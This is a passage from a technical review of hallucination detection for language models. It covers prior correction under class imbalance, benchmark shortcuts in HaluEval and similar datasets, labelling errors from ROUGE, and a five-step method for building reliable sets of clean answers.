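Researchers trained a neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on sets with different class shares. When one class made up 10% of a test set, its estimated share averaged 14.7%. Using that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share. Overestimating the share of hallucinations by almost half would matter more than these accuracies suggest, because it would make every flag look more trustworthy than it is.

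Detectors that work by prompting a language model have no known share of hallucinated training examples to subtract. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) use the model's average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. They tested this on five ordinary text-classification datasets with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for options its user supplies. The correction significantly reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on two of the datasets, by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points. Recalibrating the model on labelled examples reduced the gap much further.

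### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the hallucinated and clean answers in use are of the same kinds as those in training. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tests SMOTE, which balances the classes by blending real examples of the rarer class into new ones. This changes what the rarer class looks like as well as its share, so the assumption does not hold. The correction slightly raised the average calibration error, from 0.090 to 0.096, while refitting the outputs to held-out labelled data cut it to 0.026.

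Moving a detector from PsiloQA to RAGTruth's summaries changes the kinds of answers it sees far more than SMOTE does. PsiloQA also leaves out refusals, so a detector trained on it has seen few or no "I don't know" answers, though it will encounter them in use. The correction would lower the detector's outputs for refusals by the same amount as for all other answers, whether or not the outputs for refusals were too high.

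The outputs must also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are hallucinated. Suppose an overconfident detector's log odds are twice as large as they should be. The formula turns an output of 0.999 into 0.82, but the correct probability is 0.13. Small errors in outputs near 0 or 1 matter a great deal when the correction is this large.

Detectors' scores are often badly calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), answers that one method scored between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated 39% to 69% of the time. Another method scored 74% of answers above 0.9, largely regardless of whether they were hallucinated. Applying the formula to either set of scores would be meaningless without first recalibrating them on labelled data.

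For classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but whose rankings are sound, Elkan recommends the more practical approach of finding the best threshold by experiment. This also works for detectors, provided the labelled answers used to choose the threshold come from the setting where people will use the detector.

### Balancing the training set

Huang and Lane conclude that "class balancing alone is insufficient" as a remedy, where balancing means training on equal numbers of hallucinated and clean answers. They advise including enough hallucinations, especially of rare types, while preserving or modelling the proportions of hallucinated and clean answers expected in use. They report no experiment with balanced training data, so their conclusion is an inference from the two detectors' errors.

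A detector trained on equal classes assigns a hallucination probability of 0.5 to an answer when there is no evidence either way. If the base rate is 10%, the correction formula changes that to 0.10 and changes an output of 0.8 to 0.31. Balanced training data distorts the probabilities much less than data that is 96% hallucinated, but the outputs still need correcting.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps in a detector for objects that a model mentions in a caption but that are not in the image. Hallucinations are the rare class here, and a detector that called every object correct would be more than 84% accurate. Hallucinated objects also tend to appear later in a caption and be repeated less often, so a detector could learn to rely on position and repetition instead of checking whether the object is in the image.

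Zohrabi and colleagues therefore repeat the rarer examples until the classes are equal among objects with the same position and repetition, and train the main detector on the result. A second model, trained on the natural data, estimates how often objects at each position and repetition are hallucinated. If f is the first model's probability and g the second's, the final probability is:

fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

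This is the prior correction for a detector trained on data with 50% hallucinated examples, except that the base rate varies from object to object. It keeps the information that position and repetition provide, but prevents the main detector from using it as a shortcut.

Researchers disagree about whether balancing helps. Elkan argues that it has little effect on Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommends training on the data as it is and adjusting decisions afterwards. Zohrabi and colleagues argue that severe imbalance harms what a neural network learns about its inputs. The two arguments concern different kinds of classifier, and most trained hallucination detectors are neural networks.

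For a dataset like English PsiloQA, the small number of clean examples is probably a more serious problem than their small share. It has nearly 23,000 samples, so if 4% are clean, a detector has only about 900 clean examples to learn from. Repeating each one 24 times would balance the classes but wouldn't add any new kinds of correct answers.

### Learning from one class alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) address the extreme case in which a detector is trained on only one class. They prove that detection is generally impossible from correct statements alone, but becomes possible with labelled incorrect ones. They call correct statements "positive examples" and incorrect ones "negative examples", the reverse of the usual convention for detectors, so a reader could wrongly conclude that correct statements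 are the essential ones.

Their model has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After receiving each true statement, it guesses whether the language model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are correct.

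Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can recognize hallucinations if and only if it could also work out which world is real. One direction is simple, because a detector that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. For the other direction, the detector treats each candidate world as if it were a language model and tests it for hallucinations. True statements eventually rule out any world that lacks one of them, and the hallucination test rules out any world that contains false ones, which leaves only the real world.

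A detector usually cannot identify the real world from true statements alone, because they never rule out a world that contains all of them and more. Suppose the statements are the whole numbers. In one possible world all of them are true, and in each of the others only those up to some limit are. The language model produces every number. After receiving 1 to 50 as true examples, the detector cannot tell whether 50 is the limit, in which case the model hallucinates, or whether more numbers will follow. Whatever rule the detector uses, some order of examples will keep it wrong forever or make it change its answer forever.

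The paper's illustration, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, does not work. Detection is possible there because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

Detecting hallucinations becomes easy in principle when the training data includes incorrect statements labelled as such. Every possible statement eventually appears with an accurate label, and the detector checks whether the model produces any that are labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will appear in the data after a finite time.

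Karbasi and colleagues make assumptions that are far from practice. They assume that labels are never wrong, no statement is ambiguous, there are no prompts, and the number of examples is unlimited. Their detector also judges whether a model ever hallucinates, rather than whether a particular answer is hallucinated. They leave open how many incorrect statements a detector needs and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

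The theorem also concerns a shortage of hallucinated answers, whereas PsiloQA has plenty of those and few clean ones. The theorem's successful detector uses only the statements labelled false, but this does not mean that a practical detector can do without clean answers. The theorem's detector avoids false alarms by flagging only statements it has already seen labelled false. A practical detector has to judge new answers, and it cannot learn which ones to leave unflagged from examples of hallucinations alone.

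## Why a benchmark with equal classes can still mislead

When half of a benchmark's answers are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer can't get a high F1. But if the hallucinated answers also differ from the rest in style, length or topic, a detector can still score well by using that difference, called a shortcut, without checking whether any answer is true.

### Hallucinations written to order

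The question-answering part of HaluEval takes questions and correct answers from the HotpotQA dataset and pairs each correct answer with a false one. *HaluEval* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, using two different sets of prompts. ChatGPT then chose the more plausible one, guided by an example in which the right answer was U.S. Highway 60 and the false one was U.S. Highway 70.

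This filter was meant to make the false answers hard to spot, and it seems to have worked for readers who judge the answers by their content. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT itself classified only 62.59% of the question-answering examples correctly, when guessing would get about 50%. But the filter only chooses between two answers by ChatGPT, so it cannot remove a style that ChatGPT's false answers share and HotpotQA's correct answers lack.

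The classifier with an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval was a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned. It scored only 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. Part of this gap comes from prevalence. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates on balanced sets, its F1 would be about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+. AUROC, which a label shift does not change, allows a fairer comparison:

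| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using GPT-4-mini | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 |

The judge had no training on HaluEval, so it could not learn the benchmark's style, and HaluEval was about as hard for it as RAGTruth. The classifier, which was trained on HaluEval, was almost perfect on it. This is good evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut and that HaluEval's errors are not especially blatant.

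Falsehoods written on request probably differ from organic errors in more than style. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question, also did much better on HaluEval. A falsehood written on request is unlikely to reappear when a model answers the question normally, whereas an organic error may well do so.

The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. HaluEval's source texts average 344 characters, while TRIVIA+'s average about 9,300. The classifier's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell to 50% for sources above 5,000 characters, but F1 was only 72.5% for sources below 1,000 characters, so source length cannot explain most of the gap.

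Chen and colleagues add that prompting a model to hallucinate does not guarantee correct labels. The model may accidentally give a true answer, which the benchmark will still label as hallucinated. A detector that relies on style would then be marked correct, while a perfect fact-checker would be marked wrong.

### A large comparison with several faults

Hussain and Kantarcioglu make the broadest case that benchmark scores reflect such artifacts. Their *PARALLAX* study covers 22 detection methods, 12 language models and six collections of answers, but it reports only about 220 of the 1,584 possible combinations. It uses one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with all 22 methods, and the other 11 with four methods on two collections.

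Hussain and Kantarcioglu blame the high scores on four collections, including HaluEval, that they say show the model a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. However, *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests for language models, explains that each HaluEval prompt contains either factual or hallucinated content, and the model must decide which. The dataset stores the answers in pairs, but a detector normally sees one at a time. Any shared prompt therefore came from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's set-up, and it is unclear whether they used one, since their method section describes processing a prompt with a single response.

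The shortcut must be in the answers themselves rather than in the shared prompt, because Chen and colleagues' classifier judged one answer at a time and still reached 99.6%. Showing the answers separately is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

The text-similarity baseline, TXTEMB, is also hard to interpret. It represents each text by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and its published formula measures the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Because this gives one score per pair, both answers would get the same score and AUROC would be 0.5, not the reported 0.98.

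Perhaps the baseline compared each answer with the reference. A clean answer identical to the reference would then get a perfect similarity score, and the 0.98 would show only that false answers are worded differently from the right one, which a detector in use does not have. This explanation does not fit all the results either. If it were right, the AUROC should be near 1 wherever the clean answers are the references, but the baseline scored only 0.69 on TruthfulQA, another collection of paired answers. The 0.98 is therefore much weaker evidence of a stylistic shortcut than the classifier's result.

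Hussain and Kantarcioglu contrast the four collections with RAGTruth and HaluBench, in which they say models answered freely. A diagram in their paper shows the baseline scoring about 0.5 on both, but the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no score for RAGTruth. The 0.77 is higher than the baseline's scores on TruthfulQA and on MedHallu (0.71), two of the supposedly contaminated collections.

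The DRIFT paper offers little evidence that HaluBench's answers were freely generated, beyond the absence of answer text from the prompt. One of its results suggests that HaluBench resembles HaluEval. DRIFT, a detector based on a model's internal activations, reached 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, while most other transfers between collections were near 0.5. The paper describes this as a transfer within the same type of benchmark, although it classifies the two as opposite types. The AUROC of 0.91 that DRIFT and an older method, SAPLMA, reached on HaluBench is therefore doubtful evidence that either works on organic errors.

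The results table also contradicts the paper's claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, since one method scored 0.78 and another 0.39. The other 19 methods tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.46 and 0.57, and one further method could not be applied to it.

If they tested only about 100 answers, as their description suggests, scores in that range could reflect either no ability or modest ability. But the 0.78 is more than four standard errors above chance, so it is unlikely to be luck.

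Chen and colleagues' judge and classifier both had an AUROC above 0.8 on RAGTruth's question-answering part, so its hallucinations can be detected by other means. Many of the 22 methods look instead for signs of error in a model's internal activations. RAGTruth's answers came from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, none of which is among the 12 models in the study. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used those answers with their human labels, these methods examined Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it processed another model's mistakes. Their failure on RAGTruth would then be weak evidence about whether a model's activations reveal its own mistakes.

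Some of the other failures may also come from the set-up. SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.43 on HaluEval in this study, but about 0.91 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they generated all text with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. If that included the repeated answers SelfCheckGPT compares, they would have been practically identical, leaving it no useful differences to detect.

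The study's most useful experiment retested DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model generated freely, and AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Keeping the benchmark but changing the source of the answers is the right way to separate prompted from organic hallucinations. The size of the fall is uncertain because the new answers need new labels, and errors in those labels would also lower AUROC. DRIFT's original HaluEval score also appears as 0.91 and 0.64 in other tables of the paper. The study therefore supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion about HaluEval, but adds less evidence for it than the study's scale suggests.

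### Shortcuts in the question

HaluEval includes each question twice, once with a clean answer and once with a hallucinated one. An advantage of this pairing is that the question alone gives no clue to the label. In benchmarks of organic answers, the question usually does give a clue, because models make more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others.

Suppose half of the questions are about history and half about science, and a model hallucinates in 80% of its history answers and 20% of its science answers. Half of all the answers are then hallucinated. A detector that flags every history answer and no science answers catches 80% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones. The 80%/20% detector in earlier examples has the same rates, but this one flags every correct history answer and misses every hallucinated science answer.

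In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measure how much of a detector's score could come from the question. They study prediction, in which a detector estimates, before a model answers, whether the answer will be correct. The usual method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, which are its internal activations as it processes the question. These could contain information about the question's topic and form as well as about what the model knows.

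To separate the two, Seo and colleagues train a similar classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer a question correctly, without access to Llama's hidden states. Its input is the question as encoded by sBERT, a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

The AQE was large. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions of which Llama answered about half correctly, the question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for the probe on Llama's hidden states. On five other datasets, including HaluEval's questions with Llama's own answers, the question-only classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.70. A published AUROC of 0.7 on such data could therefore come entirely from the questions.

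Seo and colleagues identify several causes:

- **Topic.** Llama's accuracy on ParaRel varies greatly from one domain to another, so recognising the domain goes a long way towards predicting the label.
- **Question type.** On the Mintaka dataset, Llama was right on 73% of yes/no questions but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. Guessing alone gets about half of yes/no questions right.
- **Incomplete reference answers.** ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are usually marked wrong.

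Seo and colleagues subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC and attribute the remainder, 0.06 on ParaRel, to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This reading is too literal because AUROC scores do not add up in this way. The question-only classifier already reaches 0.826, which leaves at most 0.174 to gain. Some information could also be available from both the question and the hidden states, and subtracting the AQE counts all of it as coming from the question. The AQE is more useful as a baseline for detectors to beat than as a measure of self-awareness.

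### Shortcuts in the length of the answer

False answers also tend to be longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers were correct. In one experiment, a model asked to be concise gave incorrect answers that were, on average, more than twice as long as its correct ones.

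They then used length itself as a detector. The table gives its AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, alongside those of established methods:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
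| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words were according to the model's own probabilities. Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states vary across repeated answers, and semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of those answers vary. For Mistral, only semantic entropy detected hallucinations better than average answer length did. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length may explain much of its success.

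An answer might be long because the question is difficult. When Janiak and colleagues rewrote questions to be ambiguous, accuracy fell from 66% to 56%, and both correct and incorrect answers became longer. Janiak and colleagues also count refusals as hallucinations. A polite refusal is longer than a one-word answer, so some of the apparent link between length and falsehood could come from refusals that contain no false claims.

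### Correct answers in the hallucinated class

Length causes a more serious problem when it affects the labels. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Janiak and colleagues follow earlier work and label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

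Suppose the reference answer is "1915" and a model writes "Lillian Richter was born in 1915". The two texts share one word and contain seven in total, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29, and this correct answer counts as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails. If the reference were instead the full date "4 March 1915", the false answer "4 March 1932" would share two of its three words, score 0.67 and pass.

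Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 Mistral answers. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it labelled as hallucinations were wrong. That 40% understates ROUGE's usual precision, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels on the three full datasets, ROUGE's precision averaged 63% for Mistral and 73% for Llama.

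Errors of this size can make an unbalanced benchmark look balanced. If ROUGE labels 500 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated with 63% precision and 97% recall, only about 325 of the 1,000 are really hallucinated. About 185 of the 500 labeled answers are correct, and many of these were probably mislabeled because they are long. A detector that flags long answers would score higher for flagging them.

The choice of labels greatly affected some detectors' scores. For Mistral's answers to one dataset, NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but only 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Divided by the higher score, the drop is about 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and perplexity's lead over chance fell by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

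This was the largest drop, and some scores rose. Averaged over the three datasets, all six established detectors did worse for Mistral under the new labels, but perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better for Llama. Many of the gaps narrowed when the models were given example answers to imitate, probably because their answers then looked more like the reference answers.

In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their facts. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, although the detector had not become any better at finding false claims.

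GPT-4o-mini's labels are better than ROUGE's, but in the 200-answer sample, people judged about a quarter of the answers it labelled as hallucinated to be correct. Random labelling errors push AUROC towards 0.5, so some of the drop may come from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes rather than ROUGE's. People labelled the answers in TRIVIA+, so it avoids ROUGE's labelling errors.

### Whether a shortcut can be useful

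A shortcut can still be useful. If a model is bad at history, a warning on its history answers will catch real errors, and a company may not care whether the detector checked the facts. This is a fair objection to treating all question-side information as cheating, but its strength depends on whether the pattern in the benchmark also holds in real use.

Seo and colleagues tested this by training on some ParaRel domains and testing on others. The table compares AUROC on domains seen in training and on new ones. The confidence method prompts Llama for a one-word answer and uses the probabilities of the most likely first tokens.

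| Predictor | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence in a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

On new domains, the question-only classifier lost most of its advantage over chance. The probe's performance also fell substantially, which suggests that it too had relied on topic. The confidence method improved slightly, so the new domains were not simply harder to predict. It was the worst of the three on familiar domains but the best on new ones, so a benchmark covering only familiar domains would have led a team to choose the wrong method for new ones.

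Completely new domains are a harsh test. A company that trains a detector on labelled examples of its own users' questions will mostly see familiar topics, and the question-side signal may work well on those. The signal can still fail if the model changes. In the history and science example, suppose an update cuts the error rate on history questions to 20%. The detector would still flag every history answer, but it would now catch half of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag half of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

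The length of a model's answers depends on its instructions. When Janiak and colleagues asked for long answers, correct and incorrect ones averaged almost the same length, 196.9 and 197.1. Accuracy was 60%, compared with 70% for concise answers, so a detector based on length would have stopped working under the instructions that produced more errors.

Question-side signals are best suited to decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to search for a source or pass the question to a stronger model. They are much less suitable for blocking answers, because a detector that relies only on the question gives every answer to that question the same score. If a model answers 1932 on one attempt and 1915 on the next, the detector must flag both or neither.

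## How to build a sound set of non-hallucinated answers

A set of clean answers is sound if a detector can recognise them only by judging that they contain nothing false or unsupported. The five steps below remove the main other ways of recognising them. They take more work than pairing reference answers with invented falsehoods, as HaluEval does, because people have to label answers that models wrote freely.

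### Step 1: Use the same models, prompts and settings

Clean and hallucinated answers should come from the same models, with the same prompts and settings. Otherwise a detector can learn to recognise who wrote an answer, which is often easy to tell from style, instead of whether the answer is right. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on SHEEP, a dataset of answers to questions about images. They trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters and words to identify whether each answer came from people or from one of five models. In English, its F1 was 0.88 for people, 0.88 for Qwen3-VL and 0.86 for Gemma 3, but only 0.43 for InternVL3.

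Using several models is still worthwhile, because one model's errors may not resemble another's. But models also differ in how often they hallucinate. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer the same 300 questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated in 38% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 51%. A detector that ranked the answers only by which model wrote them would have an AUROC of about 0.56. Builders can remove this weak shortcut by including the same proportion of hallucinated answers for each model.

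Small differences in settings can matter too. Valjakka and colleagues limited Llama-3-8B to 96 tokens (word pieces) and the other models to 128, so some answers stop mid-sentence. If a benchmark's clean and hallucinated answers came from runs with different limits, a detector could predict the label from the missing endings.

### Step 2: Take both kinds of answer from one question

The question alone often predicts whether the answer will be right (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, *No Answer Needed*, 2025). In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, a probe given both the question and the answer scored only 0.06 to 0.10 higher than one given the question alone. Benchmark builders can remove this signal by asking a model the same question many times and keeping one clean answer and one hallucinated answer.

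Suppose a source passage states that a bridge opened in 1937, carries six lanes and closed for repairs in 1962. The question is when the bridge opened, and a model answers it 20 times:

| Answer | Times | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937. | 11 | Clean |
| It opened in 1937 and carries six lanes of traffic. | 3 | Clean |
| The bridge opened in 1962. | 5 | Hallucinated |
| The passage does not say when the bridge opened. | 1 | Hallucinated |

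The last answer looks like a refusal but makes a false claim about the passage. The best-matched pair is "The bridge opened in 1937" and "The bridge opened in 1962". They have the same author, length and wording apart from the year, and only the passage shows which is right. On a set of such pairs, a detector that reads only the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

A hallucinated answer can be paired with a non-hallucinated answer to the same question only if the model sometimes gets that question right and sometimes wrong. If it hallucinates on a question 5% of the time, 20 answers have only a 64% chance of including at least one hallucination. A paired set excludes errors that the model repeats every time. It also excludes questions that the model always gets right, which supply many of the most ordinary non-hallucinated answers.

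Some detectors can't be tested fairly on matched pairs, in which the same question has one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated answer. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so both answers get the same score and the detector gets 0.5, the chance level, even if it would be useful in practice. A benchmark should therefore include both matched pairs and a random sample of single answers.

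### Step 3: Check clean answers as carefully as hallucinated ones

Annotators can label an answer hallucinated after finding one false claim, but they must check every claim before labeling it non-hallucinated. Benchmark builders who insert errors into existing answers may skip this full check and assume that the originals contain no hallucinations, but Chen and colleagues warn that they can.

If a share e of the supposedly clean answers is actually hallucinated, and the detector catches those at its usual rate, then:

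measured false-positive rate = (1 − e)·FPR + e·TPR

Suppose 10% of the answers labeled non-hallucinated are actually hallucinated. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would then have a measured false-positive rate of 12.5%. Even a perfect detector would have a measured rate of 10%, because every mislabeled hallucination it caught would count as a false alarm.

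Label errors of several percent are plausible even with careful annotators. Two people independently labelled 300 answers from Valjakka and colleagues' set and disagreed on 29. Bao and colleagues found that agreement among FaithBench's annotators was sometimes no better than chance in the first round, but rose substantially after they discussed their disagreements. At least two people should therefore label each clean answer independently and then discuss any differences. They should not know which label the builders expect.

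SHEEP's annotators also had to write "No hallucination" in a comment box if they marked nothing. This is an easy way to distinguish answers they checked from ones they skipped.

### Step 4: Match or report length, topic and difficulty

Hallucinated and clean answers can differ in length even when they come from the same model and prompt. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), ranking RAGTruth's question-answering responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712. The same method gives 0.515 on the dataset's summaries and 0.482 on its descriptions of structured data, so builders need to check length separately for each task.

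Topic and difficulty can matter as much. In Valjakka and colleagues' set, 72% of answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, were hallucinated, compared with about 30% for each of the other two datasets. A detector that ranked answers only by their source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.69.

Builders could balance the set by keeping equal numbers of clean and hallucinated answers from each dataset. That would leave 266 of each and discard 368 of the 900 labelled answers. Alternatively, they could keep all 900, calculate AUROC within each dataset and average the results. The detector would then get no credit for ranking a hallucinated HotpotQA answer above a clean answer to an easier question from another dataset.

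If hallucinated answers really are longer in practice, matching on length also leaves out many of the longest errors and the shortest clean answers. Scores on the matched set are better evidence of whether a detector uses the content of an answer, while scores on the unmatched set are closer to the performance its users will see, so both are worth reporting.

### Step 5: Look for remaining shortcuts

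The last step is to train two simple classifiers on part of the set, one using only the answers and the other using only the questions, and test them on the rest. All answers to the same question must be in the same part, or the classifiers could memorize the question.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifiers found no easy shortcut. With 500 answers of each kind in the test part, a classifier guessing at random will score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of cases. With 100 of each, the range is 0.42 to 0.58, so a moderate shortcut can go undetected in a small set.

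The answer-only classifier should use crude features such as length and common phrases, because a large language model might recognise a false statement from the answer alone, which would be a real ability rather than a shortcut.

If a shortcut remains, builders should at least report the text-only classifier's score as a baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of their text-only baseline. This is useful, but two methods can have the same AUROC for different reasons. A stronger test is whether the detector still ranks hallucinated answers above clean ones when the text-only classifier gives them similar scores.

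Removing shortcuts may also improve trained detectors. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a balanced scheme with four classes of model-written answers, designed so that the label cannot be inferred from the answer alone. Controlling for cues such as length and phrasing in this way helped detectors work on datasets they were not trained on.

### Hard clean answers

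A random sample may contain few of the clean answers most likely to cause false alarms, so builders should add some deliberately and report them separately. Their labels can depend on whether the benchmark tests for truth or for support from a source:

| Case | Example | Testing for truth | Testing for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising fact | "The cat has three legs", about a photo of a three-legged cat | Clean | Clean |
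| Paraphrase | "Half a dozen lanes", where the source has "six lanes" | Clean | Clean |
| Hedged answer | "It seems to have opened in 1937", where the source gives 1937 | Clean | Clean |
| Refusal | "I am not sure" | Clean | Clean |
| Harmless addition | "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean", where the reference is "Blue" | Clean | Hallucinated under a strict rule |
| Common-sense advice | "Check for roadworks before you set off" | Clean | Clean if the rule allows general remarks |

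Surprising facts test whether a detector relies on what is usually true instead of checking the evidence. SHEEP uses photographs of unusual objects, such as a boat used as an ambulance, partly because models tend to describe the usual version.

A hedge should not decide the label by itself. SHEEP's annotators ignored phrases such as "it looks like" and judged the claim that followed. By that rule, "The bridge may have opened in 1962" is hallucinated if the bridge opened in 1937. Valjakka and colleagues also count a vague answer as non-hallucinated unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail.

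Refusals belong in a separate group so that they don't inflate the main set's AUROC. The detector's false-positive rate on that group can still show whether it blocks honest admissions of ignorance.

Advice that makes no factual claim counts as non-hallucinated, but annotators must check the claim in advice such as "Set off early, because the bridge closes at ten."

Additions cause the most disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators could label a sentence "supplementary", which counted as faithful. SHEEP's annotators had to mark facts that the image could not confirm, such as the country of an ordinary-looking beach. They did not have to mark inferences that the image supported, such as Paris when the Eiffel Tower is visible. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on what the detector is for, but the builders have to choose one before labelling starts.

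The wrong labelling rule can cause most sound answers to be flagged as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label their 900 answers under two sets of instructions. When the instructions were to check whether the short reference answer supported every claim, the model wrongly flagged 381 (76%) of the 499 answers that their annotator had labelled clean. When the instructions distinguished missing information from contradicted or false information, it wrongly flagged only 76 (15%) of them, but it missed 47 hallucinated answers instead of four.

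In a benchmark that used the first set of labels, 86% of answers would appear to be hallucinated, when the true figure is 45%. The few answers still labelled clean would probably be short ones with no additions, which would let a detector use length as a shortcut. In a separate test, removing the extra material from answers cut the false-positive rate of this kind of labelling from 52.9% to 23.2%.

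### Natural sampling, minimal edits and human writing

The five steps are for natural sampling, in which models answer normally and people label the results. Builders can also edit an answer to reverse its label, which produces a contrast set, or have people write answers from scratch.

| Method | What it controls | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | Keeps the real errors and style of the chosen models | Label can depend on topic and length; rare errors remain scarce |
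| Minimal edits | Topic, length and most of the wording | Editors choose the errors, and edits can leave traces |
| Human writing | Type and number of errors | Style, and how common and how obvious each error is |

Ren and colleagues took two exchanges from each of 400 real conversations, so their clean and hallucinated answers both came from normal use. This is the strongest argument for natural sampling. Its weakness is the lack of controlled pairs, which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out about RAGTruth and FaithBench. Repeated sampling can supply pairs while keeping the answers natural, but it requires more labelling.

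ReFact is an example of the editing approach. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes it as a dataset of 1,001 questions from a science forum on Reddit, each with a human answer and an altered version that is false but plausible. Such pairs are good for testing whether a detector notices a changed fact. But if every edit turns a true answer into a false one, a detector may learn to recognise edited text. Builders can reduce this risk by also correcting real hallucinations into true answers, and by making harmless edits to some true and some false answers.

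Edited answers are less suitable for detectors that use a model's probabilities or activations. The model did not generate the altered words, so it may assign them low probability for reasons that would not apply to its own mistakes.

### A test of the choice: SHEEP and SHROOM-Visions

Researchers can use SHEEP to compare different ways of choosing answers, because the same annotators labelled all of them. It contains 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. In each language, 2,300 are random outputs from the five models, and another 2,300 are outputs chosen using Gemma 3 as a judge. Gemma 3 sorted answers by apparent error type, and the builders used its labels to include more of the rare types.

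The remaining 1,600 answers come from human writers, who wrote 100 in each of the four languages. The builders translated each answer into the other three languages and corrected the translations. Writers had to imitate a model's style and include one type of mistake that a reader could detect from the image.

Annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was highest for the human-written answers, at 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the judge-balanced answers and 0.41 for the random ones. This score tends to rise when nearly all the answers are hallucinated, which weakens it as evidence for human writing, although Mickus and colleagues count it in favour. If each annotator had marked a random 88% of the human-written answers as hallucinated without reading them, they would also have scored about 0.57. Agreement on the type of error is better evidence. Among answers that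 all the annotators considered hallucinated, it was 0.63 for human-written answers and 0.43 for random ones.

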